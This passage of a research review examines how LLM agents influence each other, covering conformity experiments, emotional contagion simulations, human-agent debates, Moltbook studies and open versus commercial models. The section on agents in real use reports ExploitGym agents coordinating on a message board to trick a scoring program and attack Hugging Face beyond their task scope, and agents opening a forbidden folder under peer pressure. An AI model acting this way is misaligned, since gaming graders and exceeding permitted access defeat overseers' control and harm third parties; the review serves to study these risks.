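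The main difficulty is that "diversity" here can mean either that agents differ from one another or that each agent is easy to sway. The independence argument depends on agents differing, but the stability index is meant to measure how easily each one is swayed. When agents are easy to sway, a persuasive provocateur can make them more alike, as happened when ordinary agents adopted a planted false answer and repeated it. A fair test would vary the two separately, by giving groups similar or different starting views and making their members easy or hard to sway. Researchers could then expose every group to the same provocateur and compare the groups' final decisions.

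### Runs that differ in one hostile agent

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, used the control that the ten debates lacked. They ran discussions in pairs, with the same opening post, speaking order and random settings. In one run, the first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile. In the other, it had instructions to be constructive. The remaining agents were "engaged users" with no instruction to be rude. A classifier called Detoxify scored each message from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and the researchers averaged only the messages that the first agent hadn't written:

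effect = average toxicity after a hostile reply − average toxicity after a constructive reply

Across 200 pairs, the hostile agent made the others more toxic. Most of the openly toxic language appeared when agents could read the original messages. But some of the effect remained when agents received a running summary instead of the full transcript, even when Detoxify rated that summary as safe. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. For example, a summary might contain no insults and mention only a heated discussion with strong disagreement, but the next agent can still learn of the quarrel from it and join in.

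Cleaning up hostile messages before summarising them greatly reduced the hidden effect, whereas cleaning the finished summary could leave it in place. This may be because the summary passes on the conflict without the offensive words, so a filter that looks for such words has nothing to remove.

Agents with a summary could also read the message they were replying to, so when they replied directly to the hostile agent, that message may have caused the effect instead of the summary. A stricter test would show agents only the summary. Toxicity is also narrower than negative sentiment, so these results apply to hostility and may not extend to gloom.

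### Rudeness, stubbornness and gloom

Hostility can also affect who wins an argument. In *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025), two agents debated until one replied "convinced" or a moderator agent judged that they agreed. In the control debates, both agents were constructive. In some debates, a randomly chosen agent was instructed to be toxic, which at the highest level meant insulting its opponent and showing contempt. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), a follow-up with two more models, found that toxic debates took significantly more rounds to reach agreement and that toxic agents won more often than civil ones, whichever side they argued.

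An agent playing a contemptuous character may win simply because it is less willing to say "convinced", although the follow-up treats its wins as a sign of persuasive advantage. A fully stubborn agent wins in the averaging models the same way, by refusing to yield. Pairing the civil agent with a polite but equally stubborn opponent would show whether the insults themselves help.

A calm partner may make an agent's tone less negative. In *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025), pairs of agents talked while acting out assigned emotions. When an agitated, unhappy agent talked to a calm, neutral one, its messages became more pleasant and slightly less intense with several models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The neutral partner may have calmed the other agent, as the paper concludes, but unhappy agents might also abandon an assigned mood over time, as agents with assigned opinions often do.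 Running the same agent with an equally unhappy partner, and also alone, would help separate these explanations.

### Alarm in a simulated crowd

Most of these studies measure the tone of messages. *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) instead gives each agent an explicit emotional state and lets the agents move through a simulated space. The state has two numbers from −1 to 1, valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how agitated it is).

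Every three seconds or so, each agent goes through a loop:

1. **Perceive.** The program describes in words what the agent can see and hear nearby, such as faces, gestures, movement and screams.
2. **Appraise.** The model reads this description together with the agent's personality, situation, recent memories and current state, and returns a new target for valence and arousal. The program moves the agent halfway to the target.
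3. **Express.** The model also chooses the agent's face, gesture, voice and way of moving, which its neighbours can then perceive.

No rule copies one agent's emotion to another. An agent counts as alarmed when its valence is below 0 and its arousal is above 0.35. In a separate test of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the main model in the study, the same frightening scene produced a target arousal of 0.80 for an anxious personality and 0.37 for a steady one. Starting from zero arousal, the anxious agent reaches 0.40 after one appraisal and becomes alarmed. The steady agent needs five appraisals to pass 0.35 if its target stays the same.

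#### A front that reaches fewer agents with distance

Durupinar placed 26 agents along an 80-metre lane, four of them panicking at one end. Alarm spread at roughly one metre per second. Within 12 metres of the source, 97% of the other agents became alarmed at some point, but the share fell to 69% in the next 12 metres and to 15% in the farthest group.

The best evidence that the agents were reacting to each other comes from a test that hid some of their signals. Agents kept screaming and gesturing, but the program left some or all of these signals out of the descriptions their neighbours received. The other agents were alarmed in 60% of their appraisals when every signal was included and in 9% when none was. When only one type of signal was included, the figure was 48% for voices, 31% for gestures, 17% for movement and 16% for faces.

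Voices had the largest effect mostly because agents could hear them from any direction. Agents could see gestures and faces only within their field of view, yet gestures spread more alarm than faces did. The model's written reasons suggest this was because it treated people shielding themselves as a sign of danger, but a fearful face as a sign of how that person felt. If so, much of this contagion resembles informational influence.

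#### Lasting alarm and a calm minority

In another scene, 24 agents left a building and gathered in a safe area. The share of alarmed agents peaked at 47% within 20 seconds and settled at 22% on average, though single runs ended between 0 and 76%. Agents who calm down become alarmed again when they see someone who is still frightened, much as people can catch a disease again if it gives no immunity.

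The building probably contributed to the agents' alarm. When Durupinar ran an evacuation without an initially panicked agent, an anxious crowd (average neuroticism 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1) was alarmed in 83% of its appraisals, compared with 30% for a calmer crowd (0.3). Agents can evidently become alarmed on their own in this scene, so the plateau doesn't measure only what they caught from others.

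Calm agents reduced alarm only slightly. Replacing four ordinary members of an evacuating crowd with calm, friendly ones lowered the share of alarmed appraisals among the rest from 77% to 69%, even though the calm agents called out reassurance almost constantly. Durupinar suggests that signs of danger outweigh reassurance when an agent perceives both. A simpler possible explanation is that reassurance doesn't remove the cause of the evacuation.

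An angry minority can make a crowd angrier or mainly more fearful, depending on who is in the crowd. At a narrow gate, four provocateurs raised the share of angry reactions from 31% to 54% in a crowd of disagreeable agents, but only from 8% to 14% in an ordinary one. Fearful reactions in the ordinary crowd rose more, from 30% to 45%.

#### A different model, no wave

The result depended heavily on the underlying model. When Durupinar reran the lane scenario with GPT-4o mini, no other agent became alarmed in any of 20 runs, whereas every matching run with Gemini produced a wave of alarm.

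GPT-4o mini agents may still be susceptible to alarm. The four agents that started in a panic showed it outwardly in only 3% of their appraisals, compared with 98% for Gemini, so the other agents had almost no signs of panic to react to. When GPT-4o mini read a description of a frightening scene directly, it gave a strongly negative, agitated response. A fairer test of susceptibility would script the four agents' screams and gestures, so that the other agents received the same signals whichever model they ran on.

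### Negative words and felt emotion

Durupinar warns against treating these results as evidence that the agents experience emotions. The model is prompted to play a person in a crowd, and the "emotional state" is a pair of numbers that it fills in. In one test, the agents were all given the same numbers for a panicked state in an otherwise harmless scene, but their reactions depended on the personality described in the prompt. Agents with an anxious personality frowned and shielded themselves in all 40 trials, while agents with a steady personality kept a neutral face in all 40.

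The same caution applies to written messages. A model may produce an angry line because its prompt assigned it an angry character, because it continued the style of the previous message, or because the subject calls for harsh words. A sentiment score doesn't show which of these causes produced the line, and none of them requires the model to feel anything. Ben Chaabane and colleagues therefore treat their labels as measurements of text.

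## Experiments with people in the conversation

Developers train chatbots to be helpful to the people they talk to, which could make an agent readier to agree with a person than with another agent, even though messages from both reach it as text. People can also change their minds during a discussion, so an experiment can compare how much the people and the agents change their opinions. That comparison isn't possible in tests where peers are only labelled human, or in the ten debates with a human provocateur, who was playing a role.

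### Games with hidden agents

In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) ran 37 games, after registering the design and main analyses in advance. Ten games had seats for six people, ten for six agents, and 17 for three of each. Players chose which of four diets (vegan, vegetarian, pescatarian or omnivorous) best balanced nutrition and concern for the climate. For an hour they invited each other to private text chats, and after each chat both players could change their choice. Players earned one point for changing someone's mind and three for ending the game with the most popular choice. The two top scorers received double pay.

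The human participants were university students, and the researchers told them only afterwards whether agents had taken part. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old. Each completed chat gave both players a chance to change their opinion.

| Player | Chat partner | Type of game | Chances to change | Changed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | All people | 250 | 12.8% |
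| Person | Person | Mixed | 45 | 15.6% |
| Person | Agent | Mixed | 134 | 3.0% |
| Agent | Person | Mixed | 134 | 32.1% |
| Agent | Agent | Mixed | 148 | 25.7% |
| Agent | Agent | All agents | 572 | 19.9% |

In the 134 chats between a person and an agent, the agent changed its opinion 43 times and the person four times. After adjusting for differences between players and games, Flamino and colleagues estimate that a person's odds of changing their opinion were about six times higher after talking to another person than after talking to an agent. Because people changed their opinion only four times after talking to an agent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25.

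The exit survey supports the same conclusion. In the mixed games, the players whom people named as most convincing were 24 people and 18 agents, and those named as least convincing were 11 people and 31 agents. During the chats, 14 people said they suspected a player of being an AI, so some may have rated agents lower because they recognised them.

Participants who changed their opinion didn't always adopt their partner's. In one chat between two agents, one argued for a vegetarian diet and the other for an omnivorous one, and both ended up suggesting a pescatarian diet. Similarly, vegetarian and pescatarian diets were the most popular in mixed games, while the vegan diet was the most popular in all-agent games and the omnivorous diet in all-human games. The agents' choices shifted more than the people's in mixed games, but the agents didn't simply adopt the people's favourite.

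### Why the agents changed so often

Part of the agents' readiness to change came from their instructions. The prompt told each agent to win the other player over or make sure it was in a majority, and estimated how many players were on each side. People had the same incentive to join a majority, but about a quarter of the agents also had a "suggestible" personality, with explicit permission to change their opinion for a logical argument or to join the majority. (Another quarter had instructions to be stubborn.)

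Agents changed their opinions more often after chats with people than after chats with other agents. This may reflect longer chats and more disagreement rather than deference to people. The program allowed 30 to 50 messages in a chat with a person and 12 to 16 in a chat between agents, so agents could read many more opposing arguments from people. People also tended to favour different diets from the agents, which gave the agents more to disagree with.

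After each chat, the program gave the agent the transcript and asked whether it should change its opinion. The researchers didn't ask agents the same question without a chat, so the games don't show how often agents would have changed their opinions anyway. They could have done so often. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), separate groups of people and agents repeatedly submitted numbers to reach a shared target. People changed their numbers less as their group got closer to the target, while agents kept switching. In large human groups, 19% of players never changed their first number, but every agent changed its number at least once.

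### A debate with a chatbot

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 contested topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement opposing their opinion and could search the web. A second group debated GPT-4o, which was assigned the opposite opinion, for at least ten minutes. A third group did the same with a personalized version, whose prompt included a short portrait of the participant and their opinion, reasons and confidence.

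The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, counting changes in either direction.

| Condition | Change in people | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People's ratings changed by 0.75 points even without a debate. The standard chatbot added only 0.12 to this and the personalized one 0.18, and neither difference was statistically significant. The model moved further, but usually towards neutral and not all the way to the other side. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap between the two narrowed mainly because the model moved, compared with 36 in which the person moved more. (Jiang and colleagues report 259 participants after exclusions, but their three groups add up to 249.)

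They conclude that personalization amplified the shifts on both sides, but they compared each chatbot with the statement-only group and not with the other chatbot. A simple test using their published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference between the two versions of the model, and about 0.76 for the difference between the two groups of people who debated them. Personalization may have made the model more pliable, but the evidence is weak, and there is almost no evidence that it made the model more persuasive.

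### How the researchers measured the model's opinion

The researchers assigned the model's "before" opinion by telling it in the prompt that it strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the proposal, and they checked that its opening arguments matched. For the "after" opinion, they asked the model in the same chat to rate its final stance "based on our discussion". That rating is closer to a public statement than to a private answer.

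The model's assigned opinion was at one end of the scale, so its rating could only move towards the person's. Random variation would therefore count as influence, and so would a return to the model's own leaning, which agents with assigned opinions often show. The model's rating didn't change in the statement-only group, but that doesn't rule out either explanation, because there was no conversation during which it could drift. Pairing the model with people who only asked neutral questions would give a better baseline.

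The prompt also told the model that it "may evolve" its stance if the user made compelling points, so some movement was part of its instructions. A model told to hold its position might have moved much less.

### Accommodation and persuasion

Suppose an agent argues that high schools should require community service. A user replies that compulsory volunteering put her off volunteering for years, and the agent lowers its support from 5 to 3. The agent may have treated her experience as evidence against the policy, in which case she persuaded it. But it might have lowered its rating just as far if she had only said she disagreed, because its training favours replies that suit the user. That would be accommodation, and researchers couldn't distinguish it from persuasion by the rating alone.

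In one debate, a participant described coming to love volunteering after a school required it. GPT-4o replied that it appreciated the participant's experiences and that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion. An automatic classifier recorded this reply as a change of stance, but it could also be ordinary politeness.

According to the abstract, exchanges involving personal stories were the most likely to change either side's stance. But the model's reported rates of stance change were nearly identical, at 41% after logical arguments, 40% after emotional appeals and 40% after personal stories. Similar rates would be expected if the model accommodates users whatever they write. The program that labelled the strategies also made many mistakes on people's messages, which could have hidden real differences.

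Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing what the agent knows. In one version, the user would keep insisting on an opinion without giving reasons. An accommodating agent should still shift toward that opinion, while an agent that responds to arguments should mostly keep its own. In another version, the agent would read the user's arguments in an unsigned essay, with no sign of what the user thinks. Only the agent that responds to arguments should shift in this case. Asking the agent for its opinion in private wouldn't be enough to separate the explanations, because its earlier concessions would still be in its context and could influence its answer.

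### People and agents with the same starting point

Researchers can also compare people with agents by giving both the same material. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the United Kingdom read three Reddit comments on each of three topics. Six models then received each person's profile, starting opinion and the same comments, and predicted the person's new opinion.

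The models predicted changes more often than people made them, but people who did change tended to move further. Which group moves more can therefore depend on whether researchers count changes or measure their size. The models were imitating particular people, so this experiment tests their predictions about people rather than their own susceptibility to influence.

The wording of the statement also affected the models. Gemini 3 Flash's predicted support for a universal basic income fell by 0.54 points after the comments when the statement proposed one, but by 0.05 when the statement opposed it. People's support fell by similar amounts under both wordings (0.43 and 0.36).

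*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared whole groups of people with groups of agents. The people had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each person's initial answer to an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and let the agents hold a new discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the corresponding agent groups in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

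Across all 100 groups, hiding the other agents' messages reduced full agreement in chat mode from 87% to 31%, so most of that agreement depended on reading those messages. In reasoning mode, full agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, which means that the agents usually reached the same answer separately. That answer could still be wrong, as it was for 74% of the reasoning groups when Shao replaced the card symbols with ordinary words.

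However, agents don't always change their opinions more easily than people do. In simulated policy discussions in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), agents playing leaders and advisers rarely changed their core positions, even after acknowledging the others' arguments. Their characters included risk attitudes and broader beliefs, which the agents cited to defend their positions. Agents may hold their positions more firmly when given a detailed character than when given only an opinion.

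### From pairs to groups

One-to-one chats can show how one speaker affects another without interference from a group, but their results can't simply be added up to predict what a group will do. In Asch's experiments, one opponent produced an error rate of 3.6%, and three produced 31.8%. If the three had each acted independently, the combined rate would have been about 10% (1 − 0.964³).

The same problem applies to the diet games. At 3% per chat, a person who talks to three agents separately has about a 9% chance of changing at least once. Three agents making the same case in a shared chat might be far more persuasive, or they might persuade nobody because they look like copies of one program.

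Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a group setting in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. They formed groups of 24 and varied the number of agents. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired participants at random, and both partners described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence, and the more similar the two sentences were, the more each earned. The human participants knew that any partner might be an AI.

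With three agents, the group's final descriptions were 8% more similar than those of an all-human group. They were 23% less similar with eight agents and 14.5% less similar with 12. With 18, similarity was again slightly above the all-human level, but the group dominated by agents settled on triangles and squares, whereas people had preferred descriptions such as a sitting rabbit.

In groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial wording than the agents moved towards the people's. The number of agents alone can't explain this, because in the group with eight agents and 16 people, a person could expect to meet another person in about 65% of rounds. The agents all ran on the same model and described the shape in similar ways from the start, so people kept seeing much the same description from different agents, while other people's descriptions varied more.

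This is the opposite of the pattern in the diet games and the chatbot debates, probably because people had little reason to defend a description of a meaningless shape and earned money by matching. The participants, recruited from universities in China, had to write in English, which may have made them more willing to borrow an agent's phrasing. Chen and colleagues ran only one group for each number of agents, so some of the differences could come from the particular people in each group.

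Even here, participants read only one partner's message at a time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) included a shared discussion in which one person and two models judged a debate between AI systems. But with only one person in the discussion, people can't support each other against the agents or push an agent toward opposing views. An experiment with several people and several agents in one chat would allow both. It would also help to separate accommodation from persuasion, since an agent can't agree with two users who disagree with each other. Siding with whoever spoke last would suggest accommodation, whereas an agent that responds to arguments should reach the same answer regardless of speaking order.

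## Observations of agents in real use

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the agents would discuss, whose messages they could read and when the conversation would end. In real use, agents may work for days among thousands of others, on tasks that give them their own reasons to cooperate. Observing them can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. But observers usually have no comparison group that wasn't exposed to the influence, and they often don't know which model an agent runs on, what its prompt contains or whether a person wrote its messages.

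### Agents that found each other during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. On July 8, some began leaving messages for each other on a shared system. By July 11, hundreds were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and their goal was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and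 the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them.

The agents called themselves a "swarm" or "collective" and developed rules. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to tell them not to take a step. Many agents followed these rules, but some ignored them. Coordinators also recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to "please honor commit", and it apparently went ahead.

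In OpenAI's account, one agent stopped because its task didn't authorise an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A different agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The group sometimes restrained its members too. One agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner for access, and dropped the idea after a veto. A few agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

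### How much of this was group pressure

On July 11, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The rise began when one agent showed that the attack could extract data. This gave the others a practical reason to join, so they may not have joined just because a growing majority had.

The agents' stated reasons also suggest self-interest. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective (an agent could have several reasons). Agents that volunteered to make sacrifices often gave up less than it seems, because many believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing.

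Another possible explanation is that training had made the agents ready to cooperate before any peer put pressure on them. OpenAI says in its technical report that some agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. It still lists peers' messages among the causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

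An agent's stated reasons can also leave out the influence of its peers. Laurmaa (2026), in *Peer pressure works on AI agents*, describes a scripted test by the security company Check Point that resembled the incident. An agent had to write a report that required a file from a forbidden folder, and it could read updates from ten teammates. When teammates argued for opening the folder, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When teammates promised to obey the rule and then reported breaking it, violations rose from 44% with no such reversals to 98% with eight. In more than 400 violations, the agent never cited a teammate as a reason.

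If the agents at OpenAI behaved similarly, the count of stated reasons understates the effect of their peers. But the teammates' reports also revealed that the folder was accessible, so some of their influence may have come from this information. Laurmaa's team had also adjusted the scenario so that the agent started undecided, which made it easier to sway.

Soffer and colleagues cite the incident as an example of shared identity and strong pressure to conform. But in their own tests, describing the members of a wrong majority as fellow AI assistants raised conformity only slightly. A shared label alone probably explains little of what happened at OpenAI, although days of cooperation could create a stronger tie than one sentence in a prompt.

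The records also have limits. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, mostly in small tests. The investigators also couldn't run the main research model, so they couldn't check what an agent would have done without a particular message.

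### Whether agents on Moltbook respond to each other

On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used embeddings to test whether the posts became more alike. The average content of each day's posts soon stabilised, but individual posts remained varied. Agents barely adapted to votes or to the agents they interacted with, and none kept a leading position for long. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

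The stable average is weak evidence for that conclusion. With tens of thousands of posts a day, many agents could change without moving the average if their changes cancelled out. The lack of response to votes and partners is stronger evidence. But embeddings capture a post's topic better than its position, so an agent that switched from supporting a proposal to opposing it might appear almost unchanged.

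*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments that 148,335 agents wrote in the platform's first month. Nearly two thirds of the posts (65.6%) received no comments, and only 2.9% of the interactions were between agents who commented on each other's posts. But 57.2% of all posts were formulaic entries for a token-trading scheme. If none of those received a comment, only about a fifth of the other posts went unanswered.

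Missing data could also make agents look unresponsive. A screenshot of Moltbook's homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a count of over 12 million comments, about four times as many as Feng and colleagues collected. Ben chaabane and colleagues had fewer than 1.5 million, even though their data run until May.

Feng and colleagues found some signs of influence. Agents, especially popular ones, tended to post more after their most upvoted post, and their later posts matched their declared interests less closely. But agents were already drifting away from those interests during their first week, so the votes may not have caused the change. Agents also objected to the token posts. Of 886 posts discussing the scheme in other communities, 305 complained about it. The complaints could reflect a shared norm, or many agents could have reacted separately to the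 same spam.

### Negative posts and their replies

Ben Chaabane and colleagues measured sentiment in 2.9 million posts and their comments. Negative posts received 1.54 comments on average, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts. The table shows the sentiment of replies to each kind of message.

| Original message | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
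| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

One study concludes that agents mostly neutralise negativity, because 53.4% of replies to negative messages were neutral. But neutral replies were slightly more common after neutral messages, so this figure doesn't show that agents were calming the discussion. Negative messages drew 12 percentage points more negative replies than neutral messages did, and 10 points fewer positive ones.

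Of the replies to negative messages, 29.7% were negative, compared with 19.6% when the researchers randomly reassigned the replies. Replies therefore tend to match the tone of the original message, although this may be partly because both discuss a subject that calls for negative words. Removing the most active tenth of agents lowered the share from 29.7% to 23.5%, so a small group may account for much of the effect.

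Ben Chaabane and colleagues also found little sign that negativity spreads from day to day. The correlation between the sentiment of posts and comments was 0.55 on the same day and 0.54 on the next. They expected contagion to produce a stronger correlation the next day, but agents that reply within minutes would pass on a tone the same day.

Feng and colleagues found that conflict early in a thread made later conflict more likely, even though agents usually withdrew from hostile exchanges. A divisive subject could have caused both the early and the later conflict. The overall level of negativity is also uncertain. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) classified 5% of 5,839 comments as negative, compared with 20% in the larger dataset.

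### Posts that people write or steer

People write the configuration files that Moltbook agents follow, and these files can specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). People also bypassed the platform's agent verification to run spam campaigns. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds that one person may control several agents, and that some posts may come from people imitating agents. One person using 50 accounts could therefore make an opinion appear to spread through 50 agents.

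*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents on an automatic schedule post at regular intervals, while a person's interventions make the timing irregular. Of six viral phenomena, four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one grew out of the platform's design, and one had mixed signs. This method can miss a person who writes an opinion into the configuration file and then leaves the agent to run on schedule.

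People can also hide convergence among their agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study of Moltbook users, describes how users keep their agents' output novel as content on the platform becomes more alike. Some of the variety that Li and colleagues measured may therefore come from people.

### Two agents that sound alike

Suppose Ira posts on Moltbook that "forgetting is how I sleep", and Sol posts the same phrase the next day. Sol may have read Ira's post, both agents may run on a model that tends to produce the phrase, or both may have read the same article. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis of Moltbook, cites a paper on the same problem in human networks. Similar people are more likely to be connected, so observational data generally can't separate contagion from the effects of similarity.

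Agents can sound alike because they run on the same model. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) measured the similarity of comments on matched Reddit posts and found 0.225 for people and 0.458 for simulated agents that all ran on one model. Both groups discussed the same material, so the material can't explain the gap. On Moltbook, where agents run on various models, similarity was 0.321, but the topics were also different.

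To explain Sol's phrase, researchers would need the full text in Sol's context when it wrote the post, including its memory files and any web pages it had opened. They would also need its model version, its configuration file and a record of any human edits. Moltbook's public archives contain agents' posts but not the text the agents read. If Ira's post was never in Sol's context, Sol can't have copied it directly, though another agent could have passed the phrase on.

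If both Ira's post and the article were in Sol's context, researchers could rerun the model many times with one or both removed. The invented results below show how this would work.

| Text left in Sol's context | Runs that produce the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ira's post and the article | 40 of 100 |
| The article only | 30 of 100 |
| Neither | 5 of 100 |

Here, Ira's post adds 10 percentage points and the article adds 25. The remaining 5 points come from the model and the rest of Sol's context. Researchers should also test Ira's post without the article, because the two texts may overlap and the order of removal could change the result.

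The records from OpenAI show why it takes detailed evidence to tell whether agents copied an idea or had it independently. On July 9, an agent on the message board created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, and Wijk and colleagues believe it did so independently. The next day, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox and explicitly decided to copy it. Someone who saw only a list of mailboxes and their creation times might have assumed that the idea spread from the first one. The agent that started the board made the opposite mistake, concluding that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time when its own messages had shown them how.

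### Comparison with the experiments

Moltbook agents seem less susceptible to influence than agents in laboratory discussions, which often converge, but the settings differ. Laboratory agents usually keep seeing each other's messages, while a Moltbook agent may see a post once and never return to it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) argues that these agents lack a lasting social memory and respond mainly to the text in front of them. Based on the experiments, one would expect long-term influence to be weak under those conditions, since an agent planted to persuade the others succeeds partly because its messages stay in their context.

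The OpenAI agents were closer to a laboratory group because they had similar goals and kept returning to the same board. Their close coordination fits the experimental results, but it can't show how strong the influence was because the agents also shared a model and a reason to cheat. Moltbook's operators could measure influence directly by showing a post to a random half of the agents that would normally see it and comparing what the two halves write.

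## Do open-weight models yield more than commercial ones?

Studies that gave open-weight and commercial models the same test offer little support for the idea that developers can limit a planted persuader's influence by avoiding open-weight models, because models of one kind usually differ from each other by more than the two kinds differ on average. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, however, concluded from their ten ethical debates that open models are easier to sway. They attribute the commercial models' steadiness to guardrails, the safety training and built-in rules that keep a model from endorsing extreme views.

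### Reasons to expect a difference

Makers of commercial models train them extensively to reject harmful proposals, and this training should also work when the proposal comes from another agent. A commercial service can also add its own instructions to the prompt and filter the model's input and output. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets no such filters and can retrain the model to stop objecting.

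These reasons mostly apply to harmful proposals. One provocateur in the ten debates argued that AI systems should govern people, and safety training might well cover that. But no safety filter would stop an agent from naming the wrong author of a novel. Safety training may even make some models easier to sway, if it also teaches them to avoid conflict.

Retraining can't explain most of the measured differences either, because researchers generally tested models as their makers released them. Huang and colleagues retrained none of their six models and accessed them all through online services. In the study of workplace and social norms, YS also used online services for all eight models, including the five open-weight ones.

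### Confounds in the ten debates

The commercial and open groups in the ten debates differed in much more than how their models were released. One human provoked the commercial group, while two planted models provoked the open one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues chose open models as provocateurs because they were more flexible than commercial models with safety constraints, so the open group may also have faced more extreme arguments.

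A second provocateur also makes it more likely that the influence scores will falsely link an agent's change to a provocateur. Suppose the scores wrongly link 20% of an agent's changes to any given provocateur. If there are two provocateurs and the errors for each are independent, the scores would wrongly link 36% of the changes to at least one of them (1 − 0.8²).

The open group's comments also covered a wider range of ideas, forming more than 12 clusters of similar meaning. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that guardrails kept the commercial group's range narrower. But two agents told to be contrarian could widen a discussion even if the other agents didn't change.

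Many of the open models, such as OpenChat and early versions of Microsoft's Phi, were small and old, so their size or age could explain some of the difference. The study also misclassifies Meta's Llama as proprietary, although anyone can download its weights.

Llama, an open-weight model, looked fairly steady under the commercial group's conditions, and the study describes it, along with ChatGPT, as keeping a consistent ethical stance. The human did influence Llama more than any other model in that group, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models yield more, since some model had to rank first. Llama's steadiness is what one would expect if the group's conditions explained much of the difference.

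### The same test for both kinds

The table shows results from five studies that each tested both kinds of model in the same way. Higher numbers mean that a model yielded more, but each study measured something different, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | What the number measures | Commercial models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, January 2025 | Right answers lost after six peers gave a wrong one | GPT-4o 24% | Llama 3.1 405B 10%, Llama 3 70B 15%, Qwen2 72B 29%, Gemma 2 27B 40% |
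| He and colleagues, February 2026 | Fitted susceptibility in talks about a fictional person | GPT-4o mini 0.82 | DeepSeek V3 0.87, Qwen 2.5 0.90, Llama 3.3 0.90, Mistral Large 0.98 |
| Ko and colleagues, April 2026 | Share of solo accuracy lost when five peers argued for a wrong exam answer | GPT-4o 55%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 64%, GPT-4o mini 66% | Qwen2.5 7B 44%, Qwen2.5 14B 78%, Gemma 3 12B 99% |
| YS, August 2026 | Private opponents of a norm who didn't oppose it in the group | GPT-4o mini 64%, GPT-4o 87%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 90% | DeepSeek V4 Pro 79%, Qwen3 235B 82%, gpt-oss-120b 92%, Llama 3.3 70B 92%, Kimi K2.7 94% |
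| Huang and colleagues, October 2026 | Agents that ended on a false answer after one persuader argued for it | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 71% | Mistral Small 3.2 43%, gpt-oss-120b 46%, Gemma 4 26B 48% |

The commercial models yield less on average in three rows and more in two. None of the differences is secure.

In the test by Weng and colleagues, GPT-4o is in the middle, but its rank depends on the peers' track record. When peers with a good record gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o lost 37.9% of its right answers, more than every open model compared here except Llama 3 70B. When peers with a bad record gave the right answer, it lost 26.6%, the smallest share among the five models.

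He and colleagues tested only one commercial model, and their ranking changed when all five models talked together.

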